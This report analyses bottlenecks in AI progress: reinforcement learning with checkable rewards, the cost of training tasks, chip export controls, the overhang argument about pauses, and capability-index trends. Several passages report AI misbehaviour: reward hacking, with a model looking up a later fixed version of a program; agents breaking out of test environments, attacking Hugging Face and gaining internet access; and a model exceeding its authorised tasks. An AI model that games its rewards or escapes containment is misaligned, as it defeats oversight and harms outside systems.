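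*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced most of this gain, lowering perplexity by 5.4% in a model with 400 million parameters trained on about 9 billion tokens of ordinary text. Changing only the scale of the random initial weights in part of the model then improved the model trained without artificial sequences by 9.0%, and the advantage of the grids disappeared.

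Starting with artificial sequences never beat training on ordinary text throughout when both methods used the same amount of computation. This held for a model with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens, and also when only 100 million tokens of human text were available, because extra passes over that text worked better. Artificial sequences helped only when they were added on top of the normal computation and there were just 50 or 100 million tokens of human text. The benefit had vanished by 1 billion tokens, so developers who have trillions have little reason to expect this method to help.

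### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which researchers often call RLVR, needs a problem and a way to score answers, but no human example of the reasoning in between. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical cycle for mathematics. The model receives 48 problems and writes 16 attempts at each. A program checks every final answer and might give 1 point for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. The training method then compares each score with the others for the same problem:

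$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

Here r_i is the score of attempt i, std is the standard deviation of the scores, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. The improved model then tries the next batch.

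The method turns computation into training signal because the model writes its own examples and the scores determine which ones it learns from. When all attempts at a problem fail or all succeed, every a_i is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. More attempts therefore make harder problems usable. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 28% with 16 attempts and 92% with 128.

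Scoring a model's answers is much harder outside mathematics and programming. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained this way, improved most in fields where answers can be checked. Even in programming, a solution can pass every test and still be badly designed. Models also learn to exploit the scoring program, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a program might look up a later version that already contains the fix.

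When a task has no single right answer, people have to define success. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of slide presentations, for which a data company might hire consultants and designers to write detailed grading rules. The model can then practise as often as its developer likes, but the quality of that practice is limited by how well the rules distinguish good slides from bad ones.

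### How performance grows with computation

Khatri and colleagues found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve as computation increases:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, doubling the computation from C_mid raises the share of the gain achieved from 50% to 67%, and increasing it tenfold from C_mid raises the share to 91%.

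They tested the formula on a model with 8 billion parameters, using about 53,000 mathematics problems. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the success rate at 100,000. More computation in these experiments meant more passes over the same problems, so a limited set of problems can support a long training run.

The ceiling depends partly on the method. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer whose results have levelled off might therefore blame a shortage of training problems when the cause is a software detail.

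Other evidence shows less regular scaling. Cheng and colleagues extended two runs to nearly twice the computation used for fitting. The run with only mathematics problems kept improving steadily with the logarithm of computation, while the one with mathematics and programming levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. Epoch AI says there is little data on this kind of scaling and thinks efficiency has probably improved a good deal since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

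Reinforcement learning initially had room to grow much faster than total computation. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation for the model's earlier training on text. Ten times as much would have added only about a third to the original training computation. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning computation more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. But a 27-fold increase from 3.75% would make reinforcement learning use as much computation as the earlier training, and further growth would then depend on the supply of chips.

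### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning may only make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, since the model can learn only from answers it has tried. Yue and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this by comparing trained models with their base models, the same models before reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had hundreds.

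In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide some of the most direct evidence for this side. They ran a Qwen base model with 4 billion parameters alongside its trained version on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. When the two models preferred different next tokens, which happened at only about 4% of tokens, they replaced the base model's choice with the trained model's.

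| Method | Success rate with one attempt | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Base model with about 4% borrowed tokens | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The combined system also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning once another model had made a few decisions. But those decisions had a large effect, because each token supplied by the other model influenced everything the base model wrote afterwards, and its answers became almost twice as long. The experiment does not show that the base model would have made the same decisions on its own.

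*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. Some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training. Chance could explain part of this, since a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 23% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256. The paper's other result is harder to dismiss. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rates increased the total number solved within 256 attempts, while training on easier ones could reduce it.

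The order of the problems also seems to matter. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved slightly fewer problems within 256 attempts, on average, than the base model did. A method that chose problems according to what the model could already solve improved on the base model more consistently.

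Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if it solves a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. This standard is almost impossible to meet, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) requires only that the base model finish eight attempts and get them all wrong. Even by this looser test, it finds that new abilities are rare and most gains come from finishing in time and answering more reliably.

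*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how greater reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a solution takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes the solution 0.6% of the time. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it completes the solution 35% of the time. Users would then see the model solve problems that had seemed beyond it, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

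Cheng and colleagues come closest to resolving the dispute. They trained models on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared the results over 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, where success had been rare, the Qwen model's share of problems solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. On one set of AIME problems, that share fell even though success with one attempt rose. Across 240 questions, the trained model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

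They conclude that reinforcement learning changes how often a model chooses each strategy. It can make a rare but useful strategy common, or almost eliminate one that other problems need. The outcome depends on the base model, the training problems and the test. Their theory assumes a fixed library of strategies, so it cannot rule out that training creates new ones. But it explains how the conflicting results can all be correct, and it implies that the base model's training on text still matters.

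### Tasks, experts and attempts

A developer who relies on reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers. Several wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 to 3% of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Tasks therefore become too easy to be useful for training as models improve.

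A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Many tasks also need an environment, a simulated workplace where the model can click and type, such as a copy of a website. SemiAnalysis prices a simple copy of a website at about $20,000, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of the office program Slack. Suppliers can spread these costs by selling the same task to several customers, and they charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights.

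Suppliers of training data have so far been able to attract experts by paying them well. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of experts work with the supplier Mercor and can earn up to hundreds of dollars an hour. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, with about two thirds of revenue going to these contractors. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered it harder to supervise the experts and check their work than to find them. One supplier said this difficulty was what limited its sales.

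Attempts can cost as much as the tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens:

$$64 \times 500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480$$

If a company uses the task in five training runs, the attempts cost $2,400 in total. Erdil and colleagues argue that tasks and computation are complements, so a poor task wastes the computation spent on it. They work for a company that sells tasks, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They also use a retail price for computation, which may be well above what a company with its own chips pays. If the true cost were a tenth of the retail price, the attempts would cost $240, and many tasks would cost more than the computation they use.

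### How far computation can replace text

These attempts are comparable in scale to ordinary training. On Erdil and colleagues' assumptions, a run with one million tasks would generate 32 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. Generating tokens also strains memory more than reading finished text does. Reinforcement learning therefore relieves part of the data shortage by increasing demand for hardware that was already scarce in 2026.

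In mathematics and programming, computation has removed much of the need for new human examples. Problems with reliable answers are plentiful, models can attempt them repeatedly, and automatic scoring costs little. In fields such as law, medicine and design, developers still depend on people to create tasks and define good work. Hiring more of these people takes far less time than building a memory factory, though quality control slows the process.

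Spending also suggests that computation is the larger constraint. According to Barber and Denain, Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year after September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That sum also covers serving customers and other training, so the comparison overstates the difference. Even a cheap input can hold back progress if a company cannot quickly buy more of it at the necessary quality.

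Training in one field also cannot replace text about all the others. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the same mathematics training changed Qwen's and Gemma's performance in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Models still get most of their general knowledge from human text, along with the first rough versions of the strategies that reinforcement learning improves.

Because developers have to build tasks field by field, the data shortage is more likely to ease gradually than suddenly. A sudden easing would be more plausible if someone found a reliable automatic way to score work that now needs expert judgement. Developers could then apply their existing models and chips to that work immediately, without waiting for people to write and check thousands of grading rules.

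## Limits imposed by policy: export controls and pauses

Governments and companies sometimes create bottlenecks deliberately. A rule might halt the training of more capable models, or stop a country from buying chips, while engineers elsewhere keep improving the hardware. When the rule ends, developers have better hardware than when it began, and progress might jump. Some people oppose a pause in AI development for this reason.

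### The overhang argument about pauses

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts considered a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that then ends completely. In this scenario, chips keep improving during the ban, so the first models after it can use far more computation than the last ones before it. Capabilities then rise very quickly until they return to the old trend. This could be more dangerous than steady progress because safety researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced models, and society would have less time to adjust to each new level of ability.

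The size of the jump depends on how much hardware accumulates. During a two-year ban on large training runs, the world's AI computing capacity would grow 11-fold if it kept growing 3.3-fold a year, but only 2.25-fold if chip makers lost customers and growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, or 25-fold in two years, so to return to that trend at once, a developer would need a larger share of the world's chips as well as the extra hardware.

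Heninger looked through several hundred graphs for precedents, cases where progress followed a clear trend, paused because of an outside cause such as war or regulation, and then grew rapidly back to the trend because inputs had improved. The graphs came from AI Impacts' own case studies and from the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of them on the cost and output of a technology. He found no good example. Optical fibre had the right shape, but its stall came from technical problems with fibre itself.

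### The land speed record

The nearest match was the land speed record. John Cobb drove at almost 370 miles an hour in August 1939, just before the Second World War halted attempts on the record. He reached 394 miles an hour in 1947, but the record then hardly moved until 1963. Aircraft engines improved greatly in the meantime. Jet engines went into military aircraft first, and according to Heninger, private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and by the end of 1965 the record was 601 miles an hour.

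Even this leap did not return the record to its old trend. The record had risen by about 14 miles an hour each year between 1922 and 1939, and at that pace it would have passed 700 by 1965. Another pause followed the leap. The war explains only part of the earlier slowdown, since 18 of the 24 slow years came after it ended. Heninger adds that few people put money into land speed records. If the field had been more important, someone might have fitted a jet engine to a car earlier, and progress would have been smoother.

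Heninger also looked for technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. He could not find comparable data on production costs before and after Prohibition. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost, but drinking also depends on habits and taxes.

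The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are another possible precedent. They limited battleship construction while aircraft kept improving, and the United States built a huge fleet, including many aircraft carriers, during the Second World War. But the United States would have built many ships for the war with Japan anyway. The available figures for naval tonnage are also too unreliable to show whether construction returned to an earlier trend.

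Heninger's search is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests. He reports that many technologies paused and then grew at a similar or slower rate, but he does not count the pauses that had an outside cause. If there were only a few, there is little historical evidence for or against the overhang argument.

### Why catch-up may be rare

Heninger offers several explanations, which he considers more speculative than the search. One is that temporary bans tend to last, because the coalition that won a ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it has probably lost money and influence. When a ban ends, the rules that replace it are often stricter than those before the ban. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The Asilomar conference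 replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later. Regulators have since relaxed some of them, but the rules are still stricter than before the halt.

A ban also drives away investors and researchers. Investors can return quickly once it ends, but it takes longer to win back people who have changed careers or to attract students who chose another field. A ban can also slow improvements in the main input if the banned technology was a major buyer of it. This didn't happen with jet engines because racing cars were a negligible part of their market.

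If bans rarely end, that explains why history has few examples of catch-up, but it is little evidence of what happens when a ban ends on schedule. The loss of investors, researchers and demand for chips matters more in that case, because it would make the jump smaller. Heninger concludes that AI progress would more probably resume at a similar or slower rate than leap ahead, though he still considers an overhang plausible.

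One reply is that AI depends more heavily on its main input, computing hardware, than most technologies do on theirs, and that hardware would improve even during a ban on AI. This is partly true. Most advanced logic chips go into other products, such as phones and personal computers, whose makers would keep paying for better processors. But a ban on all AI would remove nearly all the demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, so these would not keep pace with processors as AI needs them to.

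A ban only on training larger models would reduce demand for accelerators much less than a ban on AI as a whole, because companies would still buy them to serve customers with existing models. They could use the same chips for training as soon as the ban ended, so this narrower ban is more likely than the broader one to produce a large overhang.

### American chip controls on China

American export controls are a partial test of whether other improvements can replace advanced chips, because they restrict Chinese developers' computing power but leave them free to improve everything else. If nothing could replace the chips, Chinese models should have fallen steadily further behind and then improved suddenly when the supply recovered. The rules have changed several times, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts.

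| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, covering chips designed to fall just below the old ones |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM |
| January 2025 | A licence requirement for advanced chips worldwide |
| May 2025 | Announcement that the government would not enforce the worldwide requirement |
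| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 |
| November 2026 | Controls on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |

Chinese companies had time to prepare for the HBM controls. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before the new rules blocked such sales. At eight stacks per chip, as on Nvidia's Blackwell, that is enough for about 875,000 accelerators. A stockpile of this size can postpone a shortage by many months, so a stall could begin well after the rule takes effect.

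Chinese developers also published methods that need less hardware. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s. The H800 was a version of the H100 that complied with the 2022 limits because its links to other chips were less than half as fast. DeepSeek reduced the traffic between chips by sending each token to experts on at most four machines, and it scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and compressed the model's key-value cache.

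These methods partly replaced the missing hardware, as the CES function predicts when the elasticity is above zero. It is less clear how many were developed because of the controls, since sparse models and lower-precision numbers save money for any developer. Because DeepSeek published its methods, American companies could apply them to a much larger supply of chips. Chinese models could therefore keep improving through better efficiency without getting closer to the leading American ones.

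### The gap between Chinese and American models

Epoch AI found that the best open models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models overall, and later put the lag at four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks at four to seven months. These figures are only a rough guide to how far China is behind, because many of the best open models are Chinese but some are American, and some Chinese models are closed.

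The change in the lag from three months to four is too small to count as a stall. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month, while the 90% intervals for individual models are often 3 to 5 points wide. A short lag also doesn't prove that the controls had no effect, since Chinese developers with unlimited chips might have caught up completely.

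It is also unclear how severe the shortage was. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers containing Nvidia chips. This is only one case, so it is not a measure of total smuggling.

Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in other countries. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that this remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power. The May 2025 decision left this route open but did not relieve an existing shortage, because the worldwide requirement had never taken effect.

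Learning from other models' outputs complicates the comparison further. A developer can send questions to a leading American model and train its own model on the answers. This takes far less computation than discovering the same solutions independently, so a laboratory with few chips can stay close behind the leaders, though the method helps much less in overtaking them. A short lag may therefore reflect both how quickly knowledge spreads and what Chinese developers can do with their own chips.

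The controls are a poor test of what happens when a country has to do without advanced chips, because Chinese developers had stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips and could copy some of the results of American computation. The lack of a large, growing gap is good evidence that partial restrictions do not necessarily cause a stall, but a complete, well-enforced ban might have had a different effect.

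### The limited return of the H200

The clearest attempt to ease the controls began in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports to China and Macau could not exceed half the number of chips that American customers received for domestic use. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the American government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Reuters.

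Far fewer chips seem to have reached mainland data centres. The Chinese government restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, which is about a fifth of the number a training run the size of Grok 4's would use.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would pay for only 80,000 chips. Most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong must therefore have been sold in other quarters or not yet counted as sold. On 17 November the company said that it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

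There is no good evidence that Chinese progress accelerated after this loosening. This is a weak test of whether looser controls speed up progress, because few chips arrived and those had only months to affect new models. Even a large delivery might have little effect at first if Chinese companies then ran short of electricity or suitable data centres.

The rule of November 2026 may be a better test of the opposite change. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres in any country if they offer Chinese-headquartered companies a large amount of computing power. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 has a score of about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

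Data-centre companies that already lease this much have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop their Chinese customers, according to Mint. The rule exempts chips used for social media and some other commercial purposes. If China lost the entire 24% and its capacity otherwise doubled every year, it would lose about five months of growth. The actual loss will depend on enforcement and on how many of the chips are smuggled into China instead.

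### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its training for safety reasons. In July its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments in early September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

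OpenAI's September pause was broader and began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause started, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also halted training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer.

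OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It had held back the previous update, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because that model did not stay within its authorised tasks reliably enough, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. This one comparison cannot show whether progress was faster than usual, and OpenAI had skipped a release between the two models.

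The pauses were also too short to reveal a stall or a burst. The ECI frontier rises by 14 points a year, or about half a point in two weeks, which is far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Little hardware could accumulate in that time either. The world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, or about 5% in two weeks, and OpenAI could use many of its chips for other work while the runs were paused.

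The pauses may have a longer-lasting effect because work resumed under tighter conditions, as DNA research did after Asilomar. OpenAI introduced stricter monitoring for its most capable models and estimated that it takes about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. This monitoring uses some of the hardware that might otherwise have contributed to a burst.

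## Whether AI's own record shows stalls followed by bursts

The best early candidate for a stall followed by a burst in AI is the history of neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of parameters. Researchers worked out the standard training method, backpropagation, by the 1960s, and others reinvented it in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1989, researchers combined it with convolutional networks, a design suited to images. Yet most AI researchers pursued other approaches until 2012, when a convolutional network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs labeled photographs.

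Neural networks had lacked suitable hardware and enough data. Ordinary processors could do little arithmetic in parallel, so a Google project in 2012 used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images. A year later, another project did the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips. ImageNet supplied the data that neural networks had lacked, with more than a million labelled photographs.

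Some computer scientists call this a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if its rivals are just as good. Engineers tried to build special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but too few customers would pay for them. The chips that eventually ended the shortage came from the video game industry, which was not trying to help AI. So for decades, AI hardware did not follow Rosenberg's pattern, in which a visible shortage attracts the effort that ends it.

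The field's results did not stall in the same way, since Grace estimates that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the contest's earlier trend. The contest began in 2010, so that trend is too short for a precise figure, but other methods were clearly improving image recognition while work on neural networks was stalled. In chess, the other AI trend in the AI Impacts survey, progress was so smooth that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stands out.

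AlexNet had a larger effect on how much computation researchers used. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, the 2012 model that made neural networks popular, or about 5.3-fold growth a year. AlexNet was trained on just two graphics chips, so its successors could grow quickly by using hardware that already existed.

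### A flat year and a jump in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a more careful test for the years since 2023. It draws on nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. These are some of the models that set a record on release, with scores from Epoch AI's data of September 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
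| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The year after GPT-4 comes closest to a stall, since the record rose by only 0.3 points. GPT-4 led for about a year, while later leaders held the top spot for a median of seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. But GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it appeared. Anthropic's Claude 2, released four months later, scored only 119.5. Much of the flat year may be the time other companies needed to catch up. Chips were also scarce in 2023, so the ECI alone cannot show how much of the delay came from the shortage.

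In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on the same day. They scored 135.8 and 136.6, up from a previous record of 130.0.

The AI Impacts formula turns this jump into years of progress. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. The o1 models came 0.23 years after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the discontinuity for o1-mini is:

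$$\frac{136.6 - 130.0}{3.0} - 0.23 \approx 2.0 \text{ years}$$

The flat year makes this figure larger. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses data back to late 2021 and estimates that the record rose by 8.3 points a year before 2024. At that rate, the discontinuity is only 0.6 years. Using the same rate for o1-preview reduces its discontinuity from 1.7 years to 0.5 years.

All of these are far below the ten-year threshold. Even at the slower rate, a ten-year discontinuity would have required a score of about 161, which no model in Epoch AI's data reached until April 2026.

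The size of the lead is uncertain because GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. At the bottom of that range, the earlier rate would be 7.3 points a year and o1-mini's lead would be 0.7 years. At the top, there would have been no progress before June 2024, and the lead could not be calculated.

The forum post *General capability* raises a deeper objection by comparing the ECI to an IQ scale, where the step from 85 to 100 need not represent the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The size of each ECI point depends on modelling assumptions, and so does a lead measured in years. This objection is fair, but the scale would have to be very distorted to turn a two-year lead into a ten-year one.

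### Why growth has been faster since 2024

Progress has clearly been faster since 2024, but the estimate of when the speed-up began depends on how researchers fit the trend. Epoch AI first fitted two connected lines to the ECI records. In the best fit, the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, with a 90% range for the speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times. The change came in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models were released. But because the two lines had to meet, a sudden jump in scores in September would make the bend appear too early.

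Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed this restriction and tested eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on three of four measures, although some smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well. On the ECI, the two lines are about 4.7 points apart in September 2024, or roughly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning models' rate.

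The lasting rise in the growth rate has mattered more than this jump. If the old trend had continued, the record would have been about 144 in June 2026 instead of 162. By then the reasoning models were about three years ahead of that trend, and most of the lead had built up gradually.

More training computation is a poor explanation. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4, although it came out 29 months later. xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much as GPT-5 but scored three points lower. The estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are rough, but the best models' lead evidently did not come from having the largest training runs.

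Chips may have contributed in other ways, since reasoning models need more computation for each answer and researchers need chips for experiments. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so developers had far more hardware by 2024. Higher spending paid for this hardware, as well as for training tasks and researchers, so it is an underlying cause of the other factors rather than an alternative explanation.

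Reinforcement learning has the most direct evidence in its favour. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 less than a month after V3. Both started from the same base model, and R1 used about 18% more training computation in total than V3. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI and V3 scored 133.1, with 90% intervals that do not overlap. The gain equals about a year of progress at the non-reasoning models' rate.

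Even this comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning, because R1 also writes much longer answers. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months. But the pattern of gains fits the reinforcement learning explanation well. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers. The fourth, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

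If reinforcement learning is the main cause, the faster pace may be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* makes this argument about the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take people. That length was growing about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year by early 2026. The post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once spending on reinforcement learning is a sizeable share of all spending on computation and can no longer grow faster than the total.

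### The reported slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that OpenAI and other companies were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. If those reports were right, AI may have been entering a stall just as reasoning models appeared.

The ECI shows no such stall, even among non-reasoning models. Their record score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 137.6 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025, faster than in the previous 15 months. GPT-4.5 scored about two points above the trend for non-reasoning models.

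The news reports could still have been right, because they described how much developers gained from additional computation, while the ECI measures progress over time, whatever its cause. Other improvements, such as better data, could have made up for weaker returns. GPT-4.5 also scored five points below o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. If pre-training was reaching a limit, companies had found another way to improve their models before the limit caused a visible stall.

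### Jumps on single benchmarks

Scores on individual benchmarks can rise far more abruptly than the ECI. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model scored 0.50% when the test was released in March. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under comparable conditions by early September.

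Over the same months, the ECI record rose from 158.6 to 166, the score Lee gives Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is about seven points in six months, almost exactly the usual pace.

A standard formula from the theory of testing explains how both can happen. Epoch AI uses it to combine mathematics benchmarks:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

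P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a determines how strongly success depends on ability. An improvement in ability barely raises a model's score when its ability is far below the difficulty, but the same improvement raises the score steeply when its ability is near the difficulty.

Claude Opus 4.6, which set the first ARC-AGI-3 record, scores 155 on the ECI, 11 points below Astra. If each ECI point multiplies the odds of solving a puzzle by 1.7, a model at 155 solves 0.5% of the puzzles, one at 158 solves 2.4%, one at 163 solves 26%, and one at 166 solves 63%. The first three ECI points add about 2 percentage points and the last three add 37. The factor of 1.7 was chosen here to match the two results, so the calculation shows only that steady progress can produce such a jump. Training aimed at this kind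 of puzzle may also have helped.

Combining benchmarks smooths out these jumps because scores on different benchmarks rise steeply at different times. It also hides uneven progress. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Following the whole industry instead of one company has a similar effect. Anthropic's best score in Epoch AI's data rose by 4.8 points in 12 days when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. The industry's record rose by only 0.8 points, because OpenAI already had a model almost as good.

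Grace notes, however, that a broad trend bends sharply when a narrow trend rising much faster than the rest overtakes it. The ECI came close to this pattern in September 2024, when reasoning models began setting the record scores.

### Forecasts of slower growth in computation

In 2022 CSET forecast that growth in the computation used for AI would soon slow, and thought the slowdown might already have begun, because training was expensive, the supply of AI chips was limited, and coordinating many processors in one training run was difficult. It expected researchers to rely more on better algorithms and to turn to specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

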